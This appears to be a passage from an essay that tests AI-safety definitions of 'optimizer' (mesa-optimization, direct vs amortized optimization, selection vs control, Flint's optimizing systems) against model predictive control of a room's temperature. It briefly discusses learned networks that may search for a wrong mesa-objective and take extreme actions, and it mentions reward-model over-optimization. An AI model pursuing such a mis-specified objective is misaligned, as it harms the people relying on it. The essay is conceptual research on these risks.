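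The approximation also keeps the plant stable if, at every state, its forecast cost exceeds the optimum by less than the cost of the present error. With a suitable terminal weight, an optimal step reduces the remaining cost by at least the cost of the present error, so the remaining cost still falls if the approximation adds less than that. In the room with an error of one degree, the optimal cost is 1.618 and the cost of the present error is 1, so the approximate plan must have a cost below 2.618. For the multi-core processor, the approximate controller needs 1,234 operations and 26 kilobytes, compared with 1.14 megabytes for a linearized table in the slides. That is far more than the 71 kilobytes in the slides' first example, so the size of an exact table apparently also depends on how finely the engineer approximates the plant.

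Another method replaces the whole table with a single polynomial in the state. A linear program chooses the coefficients so that the plant stays stable and within its limits. The controller then has no regions to search and very little to store, so it suits the simplest devices. However, the engineer must first compute the table that the polynomial approximates, so the method does not help when the table is too hard to compute.

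Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025), in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, do without regions altogether. At design time they solve the control problem from many starting states. For each state xᵢ along the resulting paths, they store the best input uᵢ and the remaining cost Jᵢ. At runtime the controller finds the entry with the lowest value of

Jᵢ + λ‖x − xᵢ‖

and applies its input unchanged. The second term is the distance between the current state and the stored one, multiplied by a fixed number λ. The rule therefore favors entries that are close by and have a low remaining cost. It also works for nonlinear plants, for which no table of affine rules exists in general.

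A very coarse version for the room performs worse than the optimal controller. Suppose λ is 10 and the controller stores the optimal inputs for errors of 0, 1 and 2 degrees, which are 0, −0.618 and −1, with remaining costs of 0, 1.618 and 6.618. At an error of 1.7 degrees, the entry for 1 degree has the lowest score, 8.6, compared with 9.6 for the entry for 2 degrees. The controller therefore applies −0.618, although the optimum is −1 and the entry for 2 degrees is closer. The error falls to 1.08 and then to 0.46. There the entry for 0 degrees has the lowest score, so the controller does nothing and the room stays almost half a degree too warm.

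More entries reduce such errors, and Castellano and colleagues prove how many are enough. They compute the stored solutions with state limits slightly tighter than the real ones. If every state is close enough to a stored one, using that entry's input cannot push the plant over the real limits. A second condition on the spacing of the entries bounds the additional cost. This bound assumes that future costs are discounted strongly enough to outweigh how much nearby states may drift apart. Even the room would need some discounting, because two temperatures that receive the same input stay the same distance apart.

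In Castellano and colleagues' tests, the lookup was 100 to 1,000 times faster than solving the problem online, with what they call a modest loss of optimality. It ran on a graphics processor with software for fast similarity search. All the test plants had two states, and in the example that demonstrates the guarantee, the permitted gap was five times the optimal cost. Castellano and colleagues say that tighter requirements take many more iterations, and they leave plants with many states to future work. The number of starting points also grows quickly with the number of states. A grid with 11 points per dimension has 121 points for two states and almost 1.8 million for six. Jones and Kvasnica similarly conclude that approximations based on interpolation can greatly reduce storage but do not significantly increase the number of states a controller can handle.

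## The view that only runtime search makes an optimizer

An exact table gives the same control actions as a solver, so any definition based only on inputs and outputs must classify them the same way. Under the search definition of Hubinger and colleagues, only the solver is an optimizer. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why it should matter when and where the search happens if the results are identical.

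### Bottle caps and livers

Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argues against judging a system by its effects. The definition he rejects says that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. The bottle cap meets this condition, since the water would otherwise evaporate or spill, yet it is only a rigid object that somebody designed. (Filan gives much of the credit for the example to a fellow researcher, Abram Demski.)

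One could exclude the cap on the grounds that "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimizer". Filan therefore gives another example, his liver, which is hard to describe. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and hardly anything else it could do would make him richer. By the definition he rejects, his liver optimizes his bank balance. A reader suggested calling such things downstream from an optimizer instead. Filan replied that this would make the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

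The definition can't distinguish between the room's three controllers either, and would make them all optimizers to the same degree. If the room starts one degree too warm, the total cost is about 1.6 with any of them. Without a controller, the room stays one degree too warm and the cost rises by 1 at every step.

A system that does optimize can also fail the condition. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a type of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In these cases, someone freely decides to do something, but a hidden mechanism would have made them do it if they had decided otherwise. A version for the room would have a backup controller that applies the same inputs whenever the solver is missing or scrambled. The total cost is then 1.6 with or without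 the solver, so by the condition the solver no longer optimizes anything, even though its program is unchanged.

Filan wants a definition that someone could check from a program's source code. He worries that a programmer might train a controller for high reward without noticing that the controller itself optimizes for something else, which has so far coincided with high reward. Running the controller to find out would defeat the purpose of the check. He also rejects calling a thing an optimizer when its goal predicts its behavior better than its mechanism does, because anyone with the source code can compute the behavior mechanically. Gradient ascent is his example of an algorithm that can be recognized from its internals, since each step improves the objective a little. In a later review of the post, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had developed a definition of this kind. Hubinger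 and colleagues' definition refers to internal structure but includes no procedure for finding a search in source code, let alone in a network's parameters.

### What the definition is for

Hubinger and colleagues care about search because a system that searches can work out a new action in a situation its makers did not foresee, whereas a system without search applies rules that some person or process selected earlier. They compare plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected, with humans, who can do things entirely new to evolution, such as building computers.

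They see two dangers in this. A network may search even though its programmers never intended it to, and may then take extreme actions far outside its intended use. Its mesa-objective may also be the wrong one, as in the maze with blue doors. Once training ends, the training objective no longer affects what the network does, and a capable search only makes it better at achieving the mesa-objective. The bottle cap poses neither danger, because although it may fail in an unusual situation, it won't search for another way to keep the water in.

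In the AXRP interview, Hubinger defended the focus on internal structure. Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that a behavioral definition might be easier to work with, since gradient descent mostly selects networks for their behavior. Hubinger agreed that training selects for behavior, but said this is the difficulty, because two networks that behave the same way in training can differ internally. One may search for actions that serve an objective, while the other holds a collection of heuristics without any objective, and they may behave very differently later. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favor some kinds of network over others that score equally well. To estimate whether this bias favors optimizers, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside, for example how simple it is.

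OpenAI Five, for example, played the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level, and anyone watching would say it was trying to win. Hubinger thought it probably consisted mostly of heuristics that gradient descent had selected because they won games. If so, it had a clear behavioral objective but no coherent mesa-objective. He stressed that this was speculation, because nobody could look inside the system and check.

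### Applying the definition to the three controllers

The solver fits the definition because it searches for the input sequence with the lowest cost, though some solution methods look less like a search than others. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote both the search and the cost, and neither came from training.

The objective has to be present in the computation, but the program's code need not label it correctly. In the interview, Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes its input, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the labeled one, since that is what the program selects for. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that the definition refers to high scores while an MPC solver looks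 for low costs.

The gain does not fit, because the controller never has two candidate inputs to choose from. Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe to make a similar point about learned systems. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training has no need to produce a system that searches. (They expect search to pay off when situations vary too much for such rules.)

They also say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". Such a model for the room might list every temperature from five degrees too cold to five degrees too warm in steps of a tenth, with an input beside each of the 101 entries. The controller would find the entry for the current temperature and apply its input. This involves no search among inputs, however good the listed inputs are.

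Unlike this list, the explicit MPC table is derived by an engineer rather than trained, and each of its rows holds a rule for a whole region. Neither difference adds a search over inputs. The controller may search the rows one by one, but only to find the row whose region contains the current state. At three degrees too warm, it applies the row for full cooling because three is greater than 1.618, and it doesn't compare that row's cost with any other row's.

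The bottle cap comparison is less convincing for these controllers than for the objects it was made for. A cap does the same thing whatever happens to the water, while the gain responds to the measured temperature. One reader of Filan's post proposed that an optimizer needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible actions, and a connection between them that tends to raise some objective. The gain meets these conditions and the cap does not. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not distinguish the two, because neither of them searches. When Filan asked Hubinger about thermostats, Hubinger called them an edge case, though probably a good example of a system with a behavioral objective and no mesa-objective.

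The argument from generalization also gives no reason to treat the solver and the table differently. Hubinger's two networks behave alike in training but may behave differently afterwards, which is why their internals matter. The solver and the table agree at every state the table covers, including temperatures the room has never had. If the room has always stayed within one degree of its target and then starts 50 degrees too warm, both apply −1, an input neither has used before. Treating them differently needs another justification. For example, they may react differently to a change in the goal or the plant, and an engineer can read all of a short table before using it.

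### Whether search is necessary or sufficient

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real concern is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They consider this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The LQR gain is evidence against the claim that runtime search is necessary, at least for simple tasks. It returns the room to its target from any temperature at the lowest possible cost, without searching. The cost function describes the gain's behavior as accurately as it describes the solver's. That description is much more informative than the behavioral objective Hubinger and colleagues assign to a bottle cap, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

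The doubling plant, x⁺ = 2x + u, shows how little search can guarantee. With a one-step horizon and a heavy penalty on control effort, its solver minimizes a coherent objective exactly while the state diverges. Someone who watched only the state would be unlikely to guess that the objective penalizes distance from zero.

In the interview, Hubinger accepted that the definition does not cover every possible model, or necessarily every model that he and his coauthors worry about. He defended it as covering a large variety of models that training might plausibly produce, because search generalizes well and can express complicated behavior as a short procedure. Understood this way, the definition identifies one dangerous mechanism, and a system that is not an optimizer may still be dangerous for other reasons.

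### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge makes nearly the same distinction but calls both sides "optimization". He takes his terms from statistics. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues apply the distinction to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns actions that earn high reward. They separate iterative methods, which solve each case individually, from amortised methods, which learn a function to supply the answers.

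Let J(x, u) be the total cost of applying input u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Direct optimization (their term is "iterative") takes the current state and finds

the u that minimizes J(x, u).

It does this again for every new state. Amortized optimization starts from a collection of states x₁, x₂, … and a function f with adjustable parameters φ. Before the system is in use, it finds

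the φ that minimizes the average of J(xᵢ, f(xᵢ; φ)).

At runtime the system only computes f(x; φ). The word "amortized" refers to spreading the computation done in advance over many uses that each require little computation. Another way to train f is to collect good solutions and have it imitate them.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge applies the distinction to AI safety. His standard example of a direct optimizer is a chess program that builds a tree of possible moves each turn and picks the best move. He lists MPC as another, because it optimizes over actions at every time step. He considers most contemporary machine learning amortized, because a trained network maps an input straight to an output.

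Millidge thinks amortized systems are likely to be much safer overall than direct optimizers, because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can act in ways that have nothing to do with its past behavior. An amortized system depends on how well its function generalizes from the training data, so its behavior probably stays close to what it has done before. In a postscript, he restates the question of mesa-optimizers as whether training an amortized function tends to produce a direct optimizer somewhere inside it.

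*Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, another writer's summary of the essay, describes direct optimizers as systems that choose outputs by optimizing an objective while they run. One commentator found this hard to distinguish from the 2019 definition, saying that a direct optimizer "sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer". The commentator is right about the mechanism, but a mesa-optimizer must also be the product of another optimizer. The solver is a direct optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote it by hand.

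The choice of words still affects whether one can say that the gain optimizes. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, somebody optimized the gain, but the gain does not optimize. If "amortized optimization" counts as optimization, one can say that the gain optimizes with the work done in advance, though the computation is the same. The summary also treats direct and amortized optimization as the ends of a spectrum, with humans and other sophisticated systems in between, whereas under the 2019 definition a system either is an optimizer or is not.

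### Testing the distinction on explicit MPC

Explicit MPC is a problem for the claim that MPC is direct, because it is also MPC but uses a precomputed table instead of optimizing at runtime. "MPC" therefore names a rule for choosing inputs, and "direct" describes one way of computing those inputs. The claim is easy to repair by calling the solver, rather than the method, direct.

The earlier classification has a similar ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues place control theory among methods that work out a policy separately for each state. Their example is iterative LQR, which approximates a nonlinear plant by a linear one around the current situation and calculates gains for it. If the plant really is linear, one calculation serves all states, and the controller can store the result. The Riccati recursion can therefore fall on either side of the classification, depending on when somebody runs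 it. Millidge and colleagues also list a category for functions that map a state to a whole sequence of actions. They leave it empty and suggest that such functions might make MPC more efficient. The five-row table for the room already does this, since it gives both inputs of the plan for any temperature, and Bemporad had published the method 20 years earlier. The table falls outside their category only because they define amortized functions as learned.

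Amortization's connection to data causes a more serious mismatch. According to Millidge, an amortized system learns a function approximator from examples. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that amortized estimates are generally worse than those found by solving each case.

A simple learner illustrates both statements. Suppose it can only multiply the temperature by a number, and it has seen the optimal inputs for one and five degrees too warm, which are −0.618 and −1. The multiplier with the smallest squared error is about −0.216. It gives −0.22 at one degree, which is far too little cooling, and −1.08 at five degrees, which is beyond the limit. If all the examples come from temperatures within 1.618 degrees of the target, the learner finds −0.618 and reproduces them all exactly, but it gives −3.09 at five degrees.

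The engineer calculates the table's rows from the conditions for an optimal plan, without using example states, and each row is exact throughout its region. The table has no row for a state outside the range the engineer chose, so the controller can detect that it has no answer there, whereas the learner gives an answer for every state, even when that answer is wrong.

Millidge also says that direct and amortized optimizers arrive at different solutions in the limit of infinite computing power. The direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem. The amortized one would find the best possible estimate given its data, and if the data contain no good solution, more computing would not supply one. By contrast, the solver and the table in explicit MPC already agree when computing power is limited, and the size of the tables prevents engineers from using them more widely. Unlimited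 computing power and memory would remove this obstacle for every linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost. One reader of the essay argued that unlimited computing could also generate unlimited training data for learned systems, so the amortized system would learn from everything a direct search could find.

### What the distinction still explains

The best reply is that Millidge's claims are about functions a system learns from examples, while an engineer compiles the table from a known model. Others also use the term "amortized optimization" for learned functions. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) defines it as the use of machine learning models to predict solutions quickly. Pillitteri and Bemporad (2026), in *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, say that a learned function can replace the solver "in analogy to explicit MPC", and use the term for the learned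 kind.

The claims hold under this reply, but they depend on whether the system searches at runtime and, separately, on whether its contents come from a model or from examples.

| | From a known model | Learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Searches at runtime | MPC solver | Network that has learned to plan |
| Does not search at runtime | LQR gain, explicit MPC table | Network that has learned to map states to actions |

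Millidge's amortized systems are in the bottom right cell. Their approximation errors and dependence on training data come from learning rather than from the absence of search. The LQR gain and the explicit MPC table do not search either, and they have neither weakness. A network that has learned to plan could have both if its model of the world is accurate only near its training data.

The bottom left cell is small, however. Pillitteri and Bemporad call explicit MPC for nonlinear plants intractable in general, and nobody has a complete model of the tasks that large networks perform. A replacement for search on such tasks almost always has to be learned, so it can differ measurably from the search it replaces. Another reader of Millidge's essay gave an example from language models. A developer can generate many answers and keep the one that a learned reward model scores highest, or can train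 the language model on that reward so that a single answer scores well. According to this reader, studies found that the two methods over-optimize the reward model in different ways, although both optimize for the same score.

Many practical systems combine learning with search. Millidge mentions AlphaGo, which uses learned estimates to guide its search through possible Go moves, and expects future AI systems to be hybrids too. Pillitteri and Bemporad's controller for a simulated robotic arm is a small example. The full problem covers the next 15 steps and has 141 unknowns. Their network calculates nine numbers that adjust the cost function of a quadratic program with only 15 unknowns, and a solver then finds the best first move under that cost. This is orders of magnitude faster than solving the full problem.

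This controller is an optimizer by the search definition, since it searches for the input that minimizes a cost function stored in memory. But the engineers wrote only part of that function. The network, trained on solved examples, supplies the rest, which replaces the other 14 steps of the forecast. Where the network's part is inaccurate, the solver finds the exact minimum of a cost that differs from the one the engineers wanted to minimize.

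## The view that steering a plant to a target is enough

The solver, the gain and the table all return the room to its target equally fast. If an optimizer is something that reliably brings about a particular outcome, either all three controllers qualify or none does, and the differences between their programs are engineering details.

The main argument for this view is that people care about effects. A controller overheats a house through the heat it calls for, whatever algorithm produced the command. One of Hubinger's coauthors conceded much of this in an online discussion. The coauthor wrote that behavior does the damage, so a purely behavioral definition would be good to have, but the team had not managed to find one. The coauthor preferred a definition based on search because a searching system seems likely to keep pursuing its objective on very different inputs, while other controllers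 seem more likely to stop working. The coauthor had little confidence in this argument, and the LQR gain, which works from any temperature, is a clear exception.

Another argument is that engineers often search only because they don't know the answer. In the same discussion, a commentator with a background in control theory described a hot tub at 60 °F that should be at 102 °F. One could simulate many heating schedules, but none would beat the obvious rule of heating while the water is too cold. On this view, defining optimizers by search excludes the controller whose designer understood the problem best. The reply was that search also works best when the situation is well understood, as in chess, where the rules are completely known. But a chess player can know all the rules without knowing the best move, while the hot tub's engineer knows both how the water heats and when to heat it.

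*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* says that an optimal controller may minimize a cost under some model without representing the model or optimizing over it. This describes the LQR gain. The essay uses "optimization" for route planners and also for thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill, because they all steer part of the world into a smaller set of states.

### Selection and control

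In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski responds to Hubinger and colleagues by dividing optimization into selection and control. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and receives a score for it. It can try any candidate, earlier tries do not affect how good later ones are, and only the final output matters.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only once, so it can't follow a path, miss, and go back to try another. Every steering command affects the result and changes which paths are still possible.

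Optimization is harder to measure in control than in selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped how AI safety researchers use the word "optimization", measured it by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. In selection, the possibilities and the scoring rule are explicit, so anyone can compare the result with a randomly chosen candidate. In control, the alternatives never happen, so someone has to decide what would have happened instead, and may have to infer the objective as well. For instance, the gain for the room looks better when compared with a machine that heats and cools at random than with one that stays off.

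Demski thinks both concepts are meaningful and objects to reserving the word "optimizer" for selection. He agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but the search definition also leaves out far more capable things, which he arranges in a series. The room's controllers fit into the series as follows.

| Demski's example | His description | Closest controller for the room |
|---|---|---|
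| Bottle cap | Does one job predictably, with no real sensors or actuators | A machine stuck at one setting |
| Thermostat | Measures an error and corrects it | The gain or the table |
| Living plant (the botanical kind) | Like a very complex thermostat, with no apparent target stored inside | None |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model and probably steers by formula | The gain with a Kalman filter |
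| Chess program | Considers many moves and evaluates each | The MPC solver |

The missile is the most awkward case for the search definition. It may contain a model of the world and an objective expressed in that model, and still have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it calculates its course without comparing alternatives. Demski was not sure how actual missiles work. The chess program is also a controller, since it has to play each game well and every move counts, but it contains a selection process. Demski calls adding selection in this way the best known method for building very powerful controllers. He thinks things start to resemble agents somewhere before that stage. He later extended the distinction between selection and control to trained networks, using the terms "mesa-search" and "mesa-control".

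### Kinds of object or kinds of analysis

Demski tries several ways to distinguish selection from control exactly and finds a counterexample to each. One proposal is that selection gets perfect feedback on every candidate, while control gets feedback on the outcome too late. But stochastic gradient descent is selection with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

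The multi-armed bandit is a problem that resembles playing several slot machines with unknown odds. Demski counts it as control because the player really wins or loses on every pull, even though pulling one lever doesn't change the others. Whether choices affect later choices therefore doesn't separate control from selection.

Demski's best candidate for distinguishing selection from control is the difference between offline and online algorithms. Only the end result of an offline algorithm matters, while each outcome of an online algorithm matters as it occurs. This distinction fits the controllers well. An engineer can run the Riccati recursion a thousand times at design time without affecting the room, whereas every input at runtime changes the temperature. The MPC solver does both at each step, since it works out a plan without affecting the room and then commits to an input. Demski offers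 natural selection as a counterexample, because he considers it an obvious selection process although it looks more like an online algorithm. Some readers disagreed, thinking that evolution fits his description of control better.

He ends by suggesting that the distinction may be between kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Analyzing something as selection means looking inside it for options and scores, while analyzing it as control means asking from outside how effective it is. *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of “space of possibilities”* applies this to the missile. The missile is always a controller if the possibilities are real flights, but it is a selector if it searches an internal map and the possibilities are the routes on that map.

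The same switch works for the solver, which selects among forecasts and controls one actual temperature. At runtime, the gain shows optimization only when analyzed from the outside. Whether the gain is an optimizer then becomes two questions. It does not select among candidates internally, but it does control the room's temperature. These two answers are clearer than a single verdict, but the terms remain loose. According to the same short comparison, each term stands for a cluster of correlated features, and it would be better to name the features directly. Demski describes himself as "probably still somewhat confused" about this.

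### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its effects alone. Such a system tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it will still arrive at 1.414. A satellite fails this test, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap also fails. A water molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to go back in, so the basin is no larger than the target.

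Flint's definition applies to a whole system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. In answer to Filan's question about the liver, Flint says that a person trying to earn money and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Likewise, the room and the gain together form an optimizing system, and the definition does not apply to the gain alone. Flint and the 2019 paper therefore do not strictly contradict each other about the gain, since they classify different things.

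Flint compares optimizing systems by three measures:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large the disturbances can be. Without limits on the input, the room recovers from a temperature change of any size.
- Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. The room and its controller divide clearly. A tree does not, although it grows toward its full size and can regrow after someone cuts it down.
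- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different part of a valley. For the room, this depends on which stored numbers have to change.

Dualistic systems may tolerate large disturbances to the object but hardly any to the engine. For example, one wrong bit in the room's controller could reverse the sign of the gain. The closed loop would then be x⁺ = 1.618x, and an error of one degree would grow to 11 degrees in five steps.

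### How strongly the gain steers the room

Flint's definition describes a large set of states shrinking into a small one, which is easy to calculate for the room. The LQR gain multiplies the temperature error by 0.382 at each step, so a room that starts within 10 degrees of its target is within about 0.08 degrees after five steps. The interval of possible temperatures has shrunk by a factor of 123, or 6.9 bits, where one bit is one halving. An MPC solver with the matching terminal weight applies the same inputs, so it shrinks the interval by the same amount.

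Other gains give different results:

| Gain K | Largest error after five steps | Narrowing | Total cost from one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.8 bits | 5.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 5 bits | 1.67 |
| 0.618 (LQR) | 0.08 | 6.9 bits | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 16.6 bits | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0 | Unlimited | 2 |

The LQR gain minimizes the cost function, but it does not narrow the temperature error the most. A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step and uses more effort than the benefit is worth. Someone who judged the controllers only by how tightly they hold the temperature would therefore rank the optimal one below a wasteful one. Every gain between 0 and 2 eventually brings the room to its target, so all these rooms are optimizing systems by Flint's definition, though few are close to optimal.

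One reviewer of Flint's essay thought it more natural, at least for agents, to score every state than to divide states into good and bad. A score could take effort into account. In an exchange with another reader, Flint worried that one can always invent a scoring rule by which a given system improves, so everything would count as optimizing. This danger is small in the room example, because an engineer wrote down the cost function before building the controller, but the observer has to choose an objective for a system that has no written one.

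Limits on the input slow the steering, though every starting temperature still leads to the target. If the machine can change the temperature by at most one degree per step, a room that starts 10 degrees too warm is still 5 degrees too warm after five steps. The interval of possible temperatures has only halved by then, and it takes 12 steps to bring every starting temperature within 0.08 degrees of the target.

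The doubling plant, x⁺ = 2x + u, cannot be brought to zero from every state if its inputs are limited to between −1 and 1. At a state of 1, even an input of −1 only keeps the state at 1. From 0.9, repeated inputs of −1 lead to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and an input of −0.4 then brings the state to zero. From 1.1, the same inputs of −1 lead to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. No controller can bring this plant to zero from a state of 1 or more, or −1 or less, so the plant cannot recover from a disturbance that moves it from 0.8 to 1.1. Flint holds that every basin is finite in this way and says that a system pushed over the rim of its basin "dies". The room without limits has an infinite basin only because it has an imaginary machine with unlimited input.

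### What counts as a small target

The definition requires a small target but gives no way to measure its size. The figure of 6.9 bits depends on stopping after five steps, since each further step adds about 1.4 bits. If the target is exactly zero, the narrowing is infinite for every gain between 0 and 2, and the measure no longer distinguishes a good controller from a slow one.

The amount of narrowing also depends on which quantities the observer includes. One reader of Flint's essay imagined a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The more bits the variable has, the more possible values the program reduces to one, so it seems to optimize more though its task is no harder. If the room's controller clears a 32-bit memory cell at every step, that accounts for 32 bits of narrowing, over four times as much as five steps of temperature control.

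*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* proposes precise versions of Flint's measures for a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern of cells is robust for a target within a set of surroundings if it eventually reaches the target when placed in any of them. The basin of attraction is the largest such set. In the room example, the gain is robust for "within 0.1 degrees of the target" across all starting temperatures between −10 and 10.

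This specifies the form of the definition but not how to measure size. The essay considers counting the states in a target or measuring how complex a description the target needs, but doesn't choose between them. A correction to the essay shows how easily the definition can become too broad. The essay originally counted the empty grid as an optimizing system because small groups of live cells placed on it die out. But any finite pattern is also robust to such groups, so every finite pattern would have qualified.

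### Rooms that reach the target by themselves

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push. The room would also settle at the desired temperature without the machine if its idealized walls were replaced with leaky ones and the outdoor air were at that temperature. If 61.8 percent of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature disappears at each step, the room follows x⁺ = 0.382x, which is the closed loop of the LQR gain, and its range of temperatures narrows by the same 6.9 bits in five steps. A cup of tea cools to the temperature of its surroundings in the same way, so if this room is an optimizing system, the tea is one too.

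The reviewer who preferred scores considered such cases a serious problem for thinking about AI. If optimization alone were the danger, pandemics and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as AI, although they need very different solutions. The reviewer proposed that an agent must also learn, meaning it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. By that standard, neither the gain nor the solver is an agent, because an engineer built each for one known plant.

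Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley gets stuck at a barrier, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Systems between these two form a continuous range, withstanding more and more kinds of disturbance. The leaky room is near the bottom of this range. If the outdoor air is 10 degrees too cold, the room ends up 10 degrees too cold. A machine that applies the LQR gain for the idealized room reduces the error to 5 degrees, which makes the system more robust but still leaves it short of the target.

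The wiki page *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition is accepted. It also counts simple attractors as optimizers and describes agents as the more interesting class. This position is consistent, but it makes "optimizing system" a very broad category, so to learn anything about danger one has to ask how robust the system is and what target it moves toward.

### The same label for the solver and the table

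Someone who judges controllers by their effects can accept classifying the solver and the table the same way, because two things with identical effects deserve the same label. Hubinger's example of two networks that behave alike in training but differently afterward doesn't refute this view, since Flint's definition covers every state in the basin, including those that never occurred in training.

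The basin can be hard to determine. For a plant with one state and no limits, it takes only one calculation, because the state converges to zero if a − bK lies between −1 and 1. For the doubling plant, the LQR gain passes this test, but the gain for a one-step horizon fails it. An engineer can check this without running the controller, which is what Filan wanted from a definition. Nobody has such a formula for a large network acting in the world. An observer can test the network in some situations but must guess about the others, and a well-founded guess probably requires knowing something about the network's internals.

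Adam Shimi, commenting on Demski's essay, proposed keeping both ideas under separate names. He used "internal optimization" for search and "external optimization" for acting as if optimizing something, in Flint's sense. Shimi found it intuitive that a system can optimize externally without optimizing internally, as the gain does. He also thought that internal optimization always implies external optimization. Another commenter disagreed, because a search whose model does not match the world may optimize nothing outside itself. The doubling plant's solver with a one-step horizon also optimizes nothing outside itself, even though its model is perfect.

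Shimi's defense was to draw the system's boundary around the program. Flint counts a computer that runs gradient descent as an optimizing system. Suppose an MPC solver for the room uses gradient descent and the room is one degree too warm. Starting from an input of 0, its guesses might be −0.32, −0.48 and −0.55, approaching −0.618. If someone overwrites a guess with 5, the later guesses still approach −0.618. The program for the gain multiplies only once, so if someone overwrites the product, the machine applies the wrong input. With the boundary around the computer, Flint's definition does separate this solver from the gain.

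It does so only because this solver improves its answer step by step. The same commentator pointed out that a program can also minimize a function by setting the derivative to zero and solving the equation, which involves no sequence of guesses that could recover from a disturbance. An MPC solver could also work this way for the room without limits.

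## Whether a line can be drawn between searching and looking up

In the clearest cases, anyone who reads a controller's code can tell whether it searches, and the dispute so far has assumed that this is always so. It is harder to tell with a solver that sets a derivative to zero and solves the equation, which looks more like the LQR gain than like a chess program. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search over options and an objective represented inside the system, and some programs for the room meet only one of these conditions.

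A very small problem is enough for most of the comparison. With a horizon of one step and a terminal weight of 1.618, the controller has to find the input u that minimizes

u² + 1.618(x + u)².

(The cost of the present error, x², is missing because no input can change it.) Without limits, the answer is the LQR input, −0.618x.

### An objective without a search, and the reverse

The most obvious way to search is to try every option. A program could calculate the cost of 201 inputs, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and apply the one with the lowest cost. If the room is one degree too warm, it applies −0.62. This program searches over actions, and its code contains the cost formula.

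Another program could store the model and the weights and evaluate the formula K = abP / (r + b²P) at every time step before multiplying by the state. It contains the same objective as the first program but never has two inputs to choose between, so it represents an objective without searching. The stored gain neither represents an objective nor searches.

A program can also search without an objective. When the room is too warm, a program for the clipped gain calculates −0.618x, compares it with −1 and applies the larger number. At three degrees too warm, the candidates are −1.85 and −1, and the program applies −1. This is a search, though a very limited one, because the program compares two possible actions, and it does so without calculating a cost for either.

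The lookup by Castellano and colleagues is harder to classify. It scores each stored input by combining a stored cost with a penalty for distance, then applies the input with the lowest score. Most people would call it a lookup because the controller has no model and forecasts nothing, yet it chooses an action by comparing scores across a list. Hubinger and colleagues say that tabular models are never mesa-optimizers, but the tables they describe have no scores.

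### Finding a row by comparing costs

In explicit MPC, the controller normally finds the right row of its table by testing the borders of the regions, but it can also do so by comparing numbers derived from the objective. *Efficient On-Line Computation of Constrained Optimal Control* (Borrelli, Baotić and colleagues, 2001) proposed using the value function (the cost-to-go as a function of the state) to save memory and computation. Baotić, Borrelli and colleagues published a journal article with the same title in 2008, and *Constrained Optimal Control of Linear and Hybrid Systems* (Borrelli, 2003) explains the method in detail.

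The method is simplest when the cost adds up absolute values instead of squares. Suppose that the room's cost is |x| + ½|u| for the present step and |x⁺| for the next state, with inputs between −1 and 1. The best policy is to remove the whole error if it is at most one degree, and otherwise to cool or heat at full power. For a room that is too warm, the table looks like this:

| State x | Input | Lowest cost |
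|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −x | 1.5x |
| Above 1 | −1 | 2x − 0.5 |

The controller can choose a row without the first column by calculating both cost formulas and using the row with the larger result. At half a degree the results are 0.75 and 0.5, so it removes the error. At three degrees they are 4.5 and 5.5, so it applies −1. This works because the value function is convex and made of straight pieces, so the piece that applies at each state is the highest one there.

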